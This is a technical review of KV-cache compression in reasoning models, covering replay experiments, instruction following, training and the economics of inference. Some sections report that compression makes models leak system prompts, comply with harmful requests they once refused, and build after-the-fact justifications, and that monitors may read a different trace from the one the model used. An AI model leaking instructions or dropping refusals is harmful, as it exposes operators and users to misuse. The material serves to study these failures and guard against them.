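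TensorRT-LLM offers the widest documented choice. According to its *kv cache* documentation, it can store the cache in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and supports different attention windows. In this documentation, "eviction" means discarding stored blocks that later requests might have reused, which doesn't change what a model can attend to while it writes.

TensorRT-LLM supports sparse attention through RocketKV, which permanently deletes part of the prompt's cache and then reads only some of what remains. It also supports DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek built into its V3.2 model.

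In a version from March 2026, Nvidia stated that the program didn't yet support deleting cache entries during generation. Nvidia called this a significant challenge for the way the program manages its cache and was exploring deleting whole blocks as a compromise. The program could evict entries from the prompt, but not for models with latent attention, whose caches are already smaller.

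## What compressed reasoning loses besides accuracy

Benchmarks mostly check the final answer, so a model with a compressed cache can pass while justifying its answer badly or ignoring an instruction that the benchmark doesn't score. Some evidence for these losses comes from reasoning traces, but much of it comes from compressed prompts in models that don't write long traces.

### Fixed-trace replay

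A model that reasons with a compressed cache writes a different trace than it would with a full one. If its solution is then poor, the cause could be the missing entries or the worse trace. Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, separate the two with a procedure they call fixed-trace replay:

1. The model solves a problem with a full cache, and the researchers save the trace.
2. They feed the question and the complete trace back into the model, which fills the cache again.
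3. A compression method shrinks the trace's part of the cache and leaves the question's part alone.
4. The model continues from the end of the trace and writes out its solution and answer.

Every method receives the same text, so any difference comes from the cache, apart from random variation. This is less realistic than normal use, where a method has to delete entries while the model is still writing.

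Ai and colleagues tested ten eviction methods and KIVI, the 2-bit quantization method, mainly on Qwen3-8B. They let each eviction method keep only 256 tokens, or 2.2 percent of the median AIME trace, because the methods were hard to tell apart at larger budgets.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was right and, separately, whether the reasoning shown for it was fully correct. On 400 outputs, it agreed with a human auditor about the reasoning 94.6 percent of the time. The standard is strict. In one medical problem, the model being tested calculated a body mass index of 18.13 and stated that this was within the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9. The auditor marked the reasoning as faulty even though the final result was right.

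The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct. The "faulty" columns show the percentage of those correct answers whose reasoning was not fully correct. MedCalc is a set of clinical calculations.

| Method | AIME, correct | Faulty | GPQA-Diamond, correct | Faulty | MedCalc, correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 67.4 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 6.2 |
| KIVI | 67.4 | 4.5 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 44.0 | 8.6 |
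| SnapKV | 50.0 | 65.5 | 56.7 | 76.9 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| R-KV | 49.6 | 58.7 | 55.4 | 88.6 | 40.0 | 13.7 |
| Lag-KV | 36.3 | 48.3 | 57.9 | 90.2 | 41.5 | 13.4 |
| StreamingLLM | 20.0 | 23.5 | 46.8 | 64.2 | 37.2 | 14.2 |

With SnapKV, the model still answers half the AIME problems correctly, but about two thirds of those answers come with faulty reasoning. Lag-KV matches the full cache's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but 90 percent of the correct answers with Lag-KV have faulty reasoning. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, and the model gets 50.3 percent right without a reasoning trace, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that the compressed cache preserved much of the trace.

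Compression may also have changed which problems were solved. Ai and colleagues therefore looked only at AIME cases where the full and compressed caches led to the same correct answer and the reasoning with the full cache was sound. With compression, the reasoning was faulty in 64.8 percent of these cases for SnapKV, 57.7 percent for R-KV and 4.2 percent for KIVI.

A complete trace usually states the answer near the end, often more than once. If compression keeps those tokens but drops the derivation, the model can copy the answer and make up an argument for it. This would explain why, in 94 percent of SnapKV's 89 correct but badly argued AIME solutions, the model started from the answer and built a justification around it. The paper reports 58 percent for the full cache, based on 36 such solutions, but its main results imply that there were only about eight, so the comparison is doubtful.

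In a test of retrieval from 32,000-token contexts, however, eight of the ten eviction methods lost more than half of the full cache's accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have detected the damage.

### Deletion or just less memory?

Ai and colleagues conclude from KIVI's results that losing parts of the trace does more harm than storing all of it imprecisely. On AIME, the comparison favours KIVI because its 2-bit numbers take about an eighth of the original memory, while the eviction methods kept about a fiftieth of the trace. MedCalc is a fairer test because the eviction methods' 256 tokens are a fifth of the median trace, and they still did somewhat worse than KIVI. However, KIVI's accuracy on the retrieval test fell from 78.9 to 64.3 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that KIVI stayed close to the full cache on every measure.

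### False claims in the trace

Ai and colleagues also inserted a wrong answer at the start, middle or end of the saved trace and checked whether the model's final answer changed. In one problem, the right answer was 70 and the inserted answer was 69. The model still answered 70 with a full cache, but it answered 69 with Lag-KV and 137 with HeadKV, which gives some heads larger caches than others.

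On AIME, the answer stayed the same in 92.8 percent of cases with a full cache, 61.6 percent with SnapKV and 22.8 percent with StreamingLLM. Most of the changed answers were not the inserted one, which the model adopted in only 2.2 percent of cases under SnapKV and 9.0 percent under StreamingLLM. A model that rarely solves a problem will probably give different wrong answers each time, even without an inserted claim. Running the unaltered trace twice would show how much of the instability comes from this. The inserted claims had more effect on GPQA-Diamond, where the model adopted them in 1.6 percent of cases with a full cache, 10.3 percent with SnapKV and 22.2 percent with StreamingLLM.

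### Larger budgets and ordinary generation

As the cache budget grew from 512 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered first. On AIME 2026, the reasoning stayed worse than with a full cache at every budget. On GPQA-Diamond and MedCalc, the reasoning recovered almost completely, but inserted claims still changed more answers than with a full cache.

Correct answers with faulty reasoning were much less common when the model wrote its own trace with a compressed cache than in the replay. On AIME 2026 with a budget of 2,048 tokens, SnapKV solved 8 of 30 problems, compared with 17 for the full cache, and none of the eight solutions had faulty reasoning. In the replay of the same 30 problems with only 256 tokens, it solved 12, and 7 of those had faulty reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by about 12 points with the three attention-based methods tested, and the faulty share among correct answers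 rose from 23.7 percent with the full cache to between 25.3 and 31.1 percent. With about 90 correct answers per method, the increases in the faulty share could be chance.

The replay shows that a cache can keep a conclusion and lose the argument for it, but the practical warning is considerably weaker. A model that loses its working midway often never reaches the right conclusion, so the damage shows up as a wrong answer. Losing only the argument seems most likely when a system compresses a finished trace just before the model writes its solution.

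### Instructions in a compressed prompt

Ai and colleagues also ran the replay on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. With a full cache, the model followed every instruction in 85.8 percent of prompts, compared with 84.8 to 86.4 percent with the eviction methods. The replay never compresses the prompt, which contains these instructions.

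The results are very different when a method compresses the prompt itself. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, neither of which is a reasoning model. They found that under compression a model may keep following some instructions and completely ignore others. For example, under StreamingLLM the model nearly always obeyed instructions about which language to use when compression was light, but its compliance fell quickly as compression increased.

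In their main test, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) had two parts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt and a task. The researchers compressed this prompt with one of five eviction methods, then either gave the model a request that tested the task or asked it to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage by how much of the task's text reappeared in the reply.

The ban on revealing instructions failed first when it came before the task. At high compression, leakage rose sharply while the model still performed the task well. At very high compression, leakage fell again because too little of the text was left to repeat. When Chen and colleagues put the ban after the task, task performance dropped quickly instead. The order of the instructions therefore largely determines which one fails first. StreamingLLM's recent window and the tokens SnapKV uses for scoring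 both fall in the last instruction, and H2O also favours later text because tokens tend to attend to their neighbours.

The other two methods behaved differently. TOVA, which uses only the last token's attention, kept more of the ban in either order. K-Norm, which selects tokens by the size of their keys, deleted fairly evenly from both parts but still performed badly, so deleting evenly isn't enough if a method keeps the wrong words.

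Chen and colleagues propose two fixes. One is a whitelist, which protects chosen words, here the core of the ban. The other, fair eviction, keeps the same fraction of each instruction:

kept from A / length of A = kept from B / length of B

If the ban has 100 tokens, the task has 300 and the cache has room for 200, fair eviction keeps 50 tokens from the ban and 150 from the task. The original method then picks which tokens to keep within each part. For the attention-based methods, only tokens from the same instruction count towards a token's score.

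To compare the fixes, the researchers averaged the gain in task performance and the drop in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3, fair eviction improved this score by 0.22 for StreamingLLM, 0.05 for SnapKV and less than 0.01 for H2O. Whitelisting improved it by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. Both fixes helped most with StreamingLLM, the most lopsided method. Both require someone to mark the instructions or key words in advance, which is hard to do for text that a model is still writing. Eviction rules that always keep the whole prompt avoid the problem.

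### Uneven losses across abilities

Compression can weaken some abilities while the overall score holds up, according to Gou's survey, which cites *Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Liu, Tang and colleagues mostly compressed prompts containing worked examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five eviction methods. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

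| Share of cache kept | MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.8 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 77.1 | 67.3 |
| 30% | 68.8 | 74.7 | 64.1 |
| 20% | 68.8 | 69.2 | 60.3 |
| 10% | 68.4 | 51.4 | 58.4 |

With a tenth of the cache, the Instruct model loses less than 1 percent of its MMLU score but 35 percent of its GSM8K score. The losses on common sense, code and safety fall in between. Much of the difference is probably because some tasks depend more on the prompt than others. Worked examples raise the model's GSM8K score by 50 points but its MMLU score by only 6, since most of the knowledge needed for MMLU is in the model's weights.

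Some of the arithmetic loss may also come from deleting the question. With only one example in the prompt, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.5 to 4.5 percent when the cache was cut to a tenth of its full size, which may be too small to hold the question.

The paper concludes that reasoning models withstand compression better, but its figures support this only at the smallest budget. At 40, 30 and 20 percent of the cache, the distilled reasoning model lost about the same proportion of its score as the Instruct model, or slightly more.

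One experiment did compress the cache for text the model was still writing. An ordinary Llama 3 model answered a long series of GSM8K questions in about 4,000 tokens, with 46.0 percent accuracy when it kept the full cache. With 40 percent of the cache, accuracy was 39.5 percent under StreamingLLM and 32.7 percent under H2O. With 25 percent of the cache, it was 6.3 percent under StreamingLLM and 14.8 percent under H2O. This test is closer to compressing a reasoning trace than the prompt tests are, although the output contains many short solutions rather than one long one.

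### Refusals

Compressing the cache can also weaken a model's safety training. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that models become less safe when eviction removes a large part of the cache. Quantization keeps every token but can have the same effect, according to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), which tested eleven chat models. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2 percent of the harmful requests it had refused at full precision, although its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 90.3 percent of those it had refused, while Gemma-2-9B kept refusing down to 3 bits.

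The loss of refusals has been traced to how quantization divides up a range of values. If one scale covers all of a layer's dimensions, the widest dimension sets the step size. At 4 bits there are 15 steps, so if the widest dimension spans 30 units, each step is 2 units, and a dimension that spans only 2 units is reduced to a single step. In some models, the information behind refusals lies in such narrow dimensions. Giving each small group of dimensions its own scale helps those models, while others need some layers left at full precision.

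Xu and colleagues also tested the 8-bit formats in vLLM, which is widely used serving software, but not in a live service. With the coarser format, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 30.3 percent of the requests it had previously refused, and with the finer one it complied with 7.1 percent. The effect varies so much between models that it can't be assumed to apply to the large models that Cloudflare serves with a quantized cache.

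### Checking a trace the model may no longer have

Deleting a cache entry doesn't delete the word from the saved text. A person checking the trace can still read every step, but the model can't attend to an evicted entry in later steps unless the system recomputes or retrieves it, as *KV-Rescue* (2026) points out. Suppose a trace works through three cases and ends with "all three cases give 12". A reader can confirm that each case is right. But if the first case was no longer in the cache when the model wrote the last line, the model may have relied on a later summary or guessed.

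The loss is usually partial, because other heads may still hold the token, as in *Random Attention*, and later entries may carry information drawn from it. The model may also work out the result again, and Cai and colleagues give this in *AbridgeKV* as a reason outputs grow longer under eviction. The text alone doesn't show which of these happened. An operator would have to record which positions each head kept, and even that record would show only which positions the model could attend to, not which ones it used.

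Even with a full cache, a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and eviction adds to that uncertainty. Eviction could also affect automated monitoring, because a second model that reads the whole trace may have access to evidence that the first model had already lost.

In the replay experiments, the saved trace was intact and the errors were in the solution written after it, so someone who reads only the solution could reject an answer that the trace supports. As a partial check, an operator could feed the saved trace back into the same model with a full cache, have it write the solution again, and compare the two solutions. This would reveal damage to the final explanation, but not an error the model made earlier in the trace because a cache entry was missing.

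## Experiments that spend the saved memory on more reasoning

Compressing the cache frees memory that an operator can use to serve more users or to let the model reason more about each problem. The model can write longer traces, make more attempts at each problem or practice more during training. Several groups have tested whether the extra reasoning raises accuracy.

Whether compression improves accuracy depends on the comparison. Suppose a chip has room for one full-cache trace of 32,000 tokens. With a cache a quarter of the size, it can hold four such traces, and the model can give the most common of the four answers. If that answer is right more often than a single full-cache answer, compression has improved accuracy at a fixed memory budget. But a developer with four chips could run four full-cache traces and choose the most common answer in the same way. Compression raises the best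 attainable accuracy only if it beats that result too. In *AbridgeKV*, Cai and colleagues say their compressed model can match but not beat a full-cache model trained on the same data, which they call a ceiling.

### Learned eviction and more attempts

Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, tested for a gain at a fixed budget. Hyper-scaling is their name for compressing the cache in order to generate more tokens at the same cost. Their eviction method, Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS), learns what to delete and uses no attention scores:

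1. For each new token, every key-value head computes a decision to keep or delete it from the token's internal vector.
2. A token marked for deletion stays in the cache for another 256 tokens, so that later tokens can still draw information from it.
3. The head then deletes it.

In training, the compressed model learns to reproduce the original model's next-token probabilities, while a penalty pushes it to delete more cache entries. It reaches fourfold compression within 300 training steps, which take about an hour and a half on 256 H100 chips for a 32B model. In tests on a 1B model, accuracy fell sharply when the model chose what to delete only at the moment of deletion, without the advance notice in step 2.

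Łańcucki and colleagues used three models distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the traces, the number of parallel attempts and the compression, then compared accuracy at equal cache use. They measured cache use in two ways, as the total number of entries the model reads while generating and as the largest number it holds at once. The table gives the gain in percentage points at equal reads, averaged over budgets. The last two columns show the 32B model's accuracy when both versions write a single trace with the same length limit.

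| Benchmark | Gain at equal reads, three models | Gain at equal reads, 32B | Same length, full cache | Same length, DMS at a quarter of the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| MATH-500 | 2.3 | – | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.5 | 7.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.3 | 9.6 | 57.0 | 54.8 |

DMS doesn't improve the model's scores when the reasoning is the same length. Over all three models and four benchmarks, it scores 0.4 points below the full cache on average, and the AIME difference in the table is one problem. With an eighth of the cache, it loses about 3.5 points. The gains at an equal number of cache reads therefore come from the additional reasoning that the smaller cache allows.

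These gains are also averages over the range of budgets that both versions cover, so they don't compare the best score each version can reach. The LiveCodeBench gain needs more caution because a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes the tests. Extra attempts can therefore raise the score but not lower it, and a programmer without such tests would still have to pick the right program.

Extra tokens help only if compression preserves accuracy. On MATH-500, Quest was barely more accurate than the full cache for the same number of cache reads, because its errors offset the gain from the extra tokens. At equal peak memory, DMS beat the eviction method TOVA by 5 to 16 points on AIME, but the two scored the same on MATH-500 with the 32B model.

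### A fixed window and longer traces

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole prompt and the latest few thousand tokens and deletes everything in between. This is essentially the recency window with a protected prompt that did well in *Random Attention*. The motivation is a plot of attention in one AIME trace, averaged over all heads of Qwen3-1.7B, where the prompt and the most recent tokens receive the most attention. Using this rule requires neither measuring attention nor training.

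They tested it on the same 1.7B model, with 64 attempts per problem. Throughput is for one H100 chip.

| Window | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, average tokens | GPQA, correct | MATH-500, correct | Tokens per second, 32K outputs | Tokens per second, 128K outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 35.9% | 89.8% | 8,973 | 8,737 |
| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 37.0% | 91.5% | 5,479 | 5,224 |
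| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 38.0% | 91.4% | 3,291 | 2,788 |
| 16,384 | 35.3% | 19,872 | 38.2% | 91.5% | 2,441 | 1,420 |
| Full cache | 34.2% | 19,158 | 37.6% | 91.7% | 1,477 | 448 |

Prefix Sliding was clearly more accurate than the full cache when both had the same thinking time in seconds. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to its generating more tokens in that time, not better ones. Without a time limit, the advantage largely disappears. The best window beats the full cache on AIME by 1.6 points, but the standard error of that difference could be as large as 1.5, so this is not a clear gain.

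Small windows also lose part of the saving because the model writes longer traces. With a window of 4,096, the chip produces 3.7 times as many tokens per second, but AIME traces grow by 56 percent, so it finishes only about 2.4 times as many problems. With a window of 2,048, the model writes 2.5 times as much as with a full cache and solves fewer problems. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that R-KV with a quarter of the cache also lengthened MATH-500 outputs, by 39 percent in one distilled model and 79 percent in another. These extra tokens mostly make up for missing context, which leaves fewer of the spare tokens that hyper-scaling depends on.

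Prefix Sliding needs a larger window for code, and on LiveCodeBench it matched the full cache only with a window of at least 16,384 tokens. The model tends to begin a function, reason for thousands of tokens in comments, and then continue the code after the start of the function has left the window. This fits the explanation *Random Attention* suggests for why random deletion does worse on code.

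### Written summaries and voting

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to summarize its own reasoning trace. After the model writes a block of reasoning and a short summary of it, the program deletes the block's cache entries. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194.

To make that data, Kontonis and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 rate how suitable each sentence boundary in existing traces was for a cut. A program chose the cuts, and GPT-5 wrote and graded the summaries. The method therefore relies on training and on another model's judgement of the text, and does not analyse attention.

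A summary's cache entries hold information beyond its words because the model computes them while it can still attend to the block being summarized. When the researchers recomputed the entries from the summaries alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent.

The table shows how Qwen3-8B changed with training. The control model learned from the same original traces without blocks or summaries.

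| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2026 | 11 math competitions | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Peak cache, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 54.3% | 61.4% | 73.1% | 2.71 GB |
| Control, full cache | 64.7% | 49.2% | 57.8% | 70.0% | 2.82 GB |
| MEMENTO | 57.3% | 45.1% | 55.8% | 66.5% | 1.08 GB |
| MEMENTO after reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 68.8% | 1.48 GB |

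About half of the loss on the math competitions comes from the training data, since the control model lost accuracy too. Reinforcement learning brought MEMENTO back to roughly the control's level, but it stayed below the original model everywhere in the table except on GPQA-Diamond, where it led by 1.5 points. That lead is smaller than the margin of error, and the original model didn't get the same extra training. The losses were smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which fell from 75.2 to 72.6 percent on AIME 2026 before any reinforcement learning.

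Kontonis and colleagues also spent the saving on more attempts. They report that a majority vote over two or three compressed attempts matches one full-cache attempt on AIME 2026, for models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The result for two attempts is odd. If a model is right with probability p and the program breaks ties at random, the chance that a vote of two is right is

p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p

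so the vote can't help. The reported improvement may come from ignoring attempts that never reached an answer.

Voting among three compressed attempts can help, but running them together would need 27 to 55 percent more peak memory than one full-cache attempt if their peaks coincide. By these figures, voting recovers the accuracy lost to compression but shows no gain, even at a fixed budget.

Kontonis and colleagues also counted the AIME problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Across nine combinations of model and year, the share solved was on average 2.6 percentage points lower for the compressed models than for the originals. In one combination, the compressed model solved one more problem than the original. Compression thus barely changed which problems a model could solve, which is evidence against the idea that it lets a model solve new ones.

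### Practice solutions from a compressed model

The R-KV paper proposes using its compression method in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many solutions to practice problems and each update makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely. Writing the solutions takes about 70 percent of the total training time, so a smaller cache could make training cheaper or allow more of it.

The model writes with a compressed cache, but the update usually applies to the model with a full cache. This is a problem because a token that was likely with half the trace missing may be very unlikely with all of it present. In *Sparse-RL*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models this way, with a cache budget of 512 tokens and solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. When they used R-KV with a 7B model and no correction, rewards began to fall after about 200 steps.

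Their correction compares the probabilities that the two versions give each token:

ξ = p_full / p_compressed

The filter discards any solution containing a token with a ξ below 0.0001. The weight of every remaining token is multiplied by its ξ, so a token with a probability of 0.5 under the compressed cache and 0.4 under the full one counts at 0.8 of its normal weight. In the 3B model, the filter discarded 7 percent of solutions. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

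| Model | Before training | Full cache | R-KV, uncorrected | R-KV, corrected | SnapKV, uncorrected | SnapKV, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 22.3 | 36.2 | 26.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4 | 53.1 | 45.1 | 51.4 | 34.0 | 48.5 |

Corrected training used 35 to 53 percent less cache and came close to full-cache training. In the Qwen models, the R-KV result was 0.8 points above the full-cache result at 1.5B and 1.7 points below it at 7B. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that larger models tolerate the compression better.

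The mismatch also shrank during training. For the 7B model, the KL divergence between the version that generated the text and the version being updated began at about 0.001, ten times the level in full-cache training, and settled at a lower value after about 200 steps. The trained models had apparently adapted to gaps in the cache. When Luo and colleagues tested the 3B model with R-KV on, it solved 61.8 percent of MATH-500 after training with compression and 54.2 percent after full-cache training.

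In *How to Compress KV Cache in RL Post-Training?*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) remove the mismatch by recording which tokens each head deleted while the model wrote, then hiding the same tokens during the update. They also run a second pass with the full cache and train the masked version to match the unmasked one. With SnapKV and half of the cache, their 4B model reached 73.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 74.5 percent for full-cache training and 64.3 percent for SnapKV without correction.

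Zhu and colleagues' version of Sparse-RL reached 71.2 percent, but they set it to discard the 20 percent of solutions with the largest mismatch, almost three times the share that Luo and colleagues measured. This setting may have put it at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues also found that choosing tokens by attention gave better summaries of Reddit posts than choosing them at random. They observe that keeping only recent tokens loses facts from the start of the prompt, so part of SnapKV's advantage may again come from keeping more of the prompt.

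In *Sparrow*, Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026) use sparse selection instead of eviction, so they save time but not memory. They measure the mismatch at each token by the overlap between the two next-token probability distributions, which is 1 when the distributions are identical. Average overlap is a poor warning sign of collapse. A 1.7B model trained stably when it read 4,096 tokens per step, with an average overlap of 0.977, but collapsed when it read 2,560, with an average of 0.968.

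Most tokens match almost perfectly, and a few match very badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore watch the fifth percentile, the overlap that 95 percent of tokens exceed. Training stayed stable when they held it at 0.86 by reading more of the cache as the trace grew. They trained four Qwen3 models on traces of up to 37,000 tokens:

| Model | Speedup in writing | Speedup of a whole training step | AIME 2025, full attention | AIME 2025, sparse |
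|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.21 | 1.97 | 43.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.41 | 2.11 | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.06 | 1.81 | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.48 | 1.35 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The speedup is smaller at 14B because attention takes a smaller share of the work in larger models, and because a larger model must read more of the cache to keep the same overlap. One pass through the training problems took 190 hours on 32 H200 chips at this size. If that is the time with full attention, sparse selection saves about two days. It produces a model of the same quality for less money. The researchers didn't use the saved time for further training to see whether the model would improve.

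Muennighoff and colleagues used the saved memory for longer practice traces. They compared two training runs that used nearly the same amount of memory. One used full attention and limited each trace to 8,192 tokens, while the other used a sliding window of 8,192 tokens and allowed much longer traces. The second run earned higher rewards. The paper also reports practice traces of more than 100,000 tokens.

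To limit the resources needed for updates, the researchers computed them from only the last window of each trace, with earlier tokens as context. In a test with a window of 2,048 tokens, the KL divergence between the version that wrote the traces and the version used for updates exceeded 0.1 when the latter was given only that window. The divergence fell substantially with 4,096 tokens and slightly further with 8,192.

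This is a gain at a fixed memory budget, against a weak baseline. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B already writes about 19,000 tokens on an average AIME problem, so a limit of 8,192 tokens cuts off many of its solutions. A developer with more memory would raise the limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave Prefix Sliding and full attention the same trace length in a short run with a 7B model, the two performed about equally well.

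## Whether cheaper inference advances the frontier

In the experiments that spent saved memory on more reasoning, accuracy rose at a fixed budget, but a developer with enough memory for a full cache could usually do as well. This is the main reason for calling the spillover from cache research cost-reducing. The argument has three premises:

1. Eviction leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't add knowledge or skills.
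2. In most tests, a model with a compressed cache at best matches the same model with a full one.
3. What remains is a lower price for an ability that the model already had.

All of this holds for an operator who adds eviction to a finished model and changes nothing else, but each premise is incomplete. A reasoning model's accuracy depends on how many tokens it writes as well as on its weights, so a developer can raise it without changing the weights. Most accuracy tests set the same length limit with and without eviction, which prevents the model from using the saved memory for longer traces. Some abilities also exist only in principle because using them would take more chips than any developer can spare. Cheaper inference can make those abilities usable in practice.

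### One saving, two uses

Pilz and colleagues write performance p as a function of spending i, p = f(i), where f improves as chips and algorithms get better. After an improvement, a developer can get the same performance for less money (the access effect) or more performance for the same money (the performance effect). They had training in mind, where the cost of getting an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, but the distinction applies equally well to running a model.

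Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a set of problems, writing 20,000 tokens per problem at a cost of $1, and that every tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points of accuracy. Doubling the tokens then adds 30 × log₁₀ 2, or about 9 points. Suppose also that compression halves the cost of each token without affecting accuracy. Developer A uses compression to cut prices, and developer B uses it to double the length of the traces. Developer C has no compression and pays for longer traces.

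| | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 20,000 | $1.00 | 60% |
| Developer A | 20,000 | $0.50 | 60% |
| Developer B | 40,000 | $1.00 | 69% |
| Developer C | 40,000 | $2.00 | 69% |

B does better than before for the same money, but C gets the same score as B without compression. B has advanced the frontier only if nobody has the money or the chips to do what C does. Somebody always has enough of both for a single math problem, but that is much less certain for a task that takes thousands of agents several days.

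Real methods also reduce accuracy somewhat. With random deletion, Qwen3-4B finished about 1.37 times as many attempts in the same chip time. On the assumed curve, 1.37 times as much reasoning would add about 4 points, but deletion lowered the model's score by roughly that much in the accuracy tests, so B would gain nothing. AbridgeKV finished problems 3.2 times as fast and lost less than a point, which would leave B about 14 points ahead.

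For cheaper inference to advance the frontier, performance must also keep rising as reasoning gets longer. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so greater efficiency no longer helps the leaders much, while smaller developers can still catch up. One small model may have reached a ceiling in the Prefix Sliding results, because the method's advantage over the full cache largely disappeared without a time limit. Once longer reasoning stops helping, the saving can only be used to cut prices, as A does.

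### When chips are scarce

C's option disappears if there aren't enough chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on token counts from Google and other providers that mix models of unknown size. The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce, according to Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026). If these trends continue, saving memory could have some of the same effect as adding chips, and compression could let B reach results that could not be reached by spending more.

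However, the richest developers may be able to get around the shortage by outbidding some other users of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power goes to smaller language-model companies and to other uses, such as recommender systems and image generation.

How much cache compression would relieve a shortage depends on the model and hardware. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, runs on racks of 72 Nvidia chips with 13.4 TB of memory. Kimi uses latent attention, and at 8-bit precision its cache takes about 35,000 bytes per token. That is roughly a quarter of what the 8B Llama model needs at 16-bit precision, although Kimi is more than 100 times as large.

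In Epoch AI's theoretical model, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at about 130 simultaneous requests when prompts are 25,000 tokens and replies are 1,000. By the same figures, the cache for those requests fills less than 1 percent of the rack's memory, so deleting entries to make room for more requests would be pointless in this case.

When a short question leads to a long reasoning trace, there is little prompt to process, so the arithmetic units have less to do. Epoch AI identifies reading the cache as the main bottleneck when a model generates text. Sparse selection reduces this reading, as eviction does, but without deleting anything. This may be partly why DeepSeek built sparse attention into V3.2 while eviction from the trace remains mostly in research code.

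Hardware is also improving quickly. In November 2026, Jason Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown faster than its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, which grew only 2.6-fold. The gap suggests that arithmetic operations are a poor measure of how much work agents can do. Li's estimate comes from chip sales and an index of inference performance, so it doesn't show how much cache compression contributed. The 1.58-fold throughput gain from random deletion on Qwen3-4B equals less than four months of growth at 4.6-fold a year.

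The saving looks even smaller when compared with falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that no other transformative technology has become cheaper this fast. The table shows how long each trend takes to match two of the savings measured for cache compression.

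| Saving | At 9-fold a year | At 900-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion on Qwen3-4B, 23% per solved problem | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| AbridgeKV, 3.2 times as many problems finished | 6 months | 2 months |

The trend already reflects any compression that providers have adopted, along with better chips and smaller models that do the work of larger ones. Cache compression probably accounts for a modest part of it.

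### Cheaper practice and cheaper research

The assumption that the weights stay the same no longer holds when developers use compression in reinforcement learning, where cheaper text generation allows more training for the same money. Sparrow made this training faster, but no experiment described so far has used such savings to produce a model that clearly beats the best one trained with a full cache.

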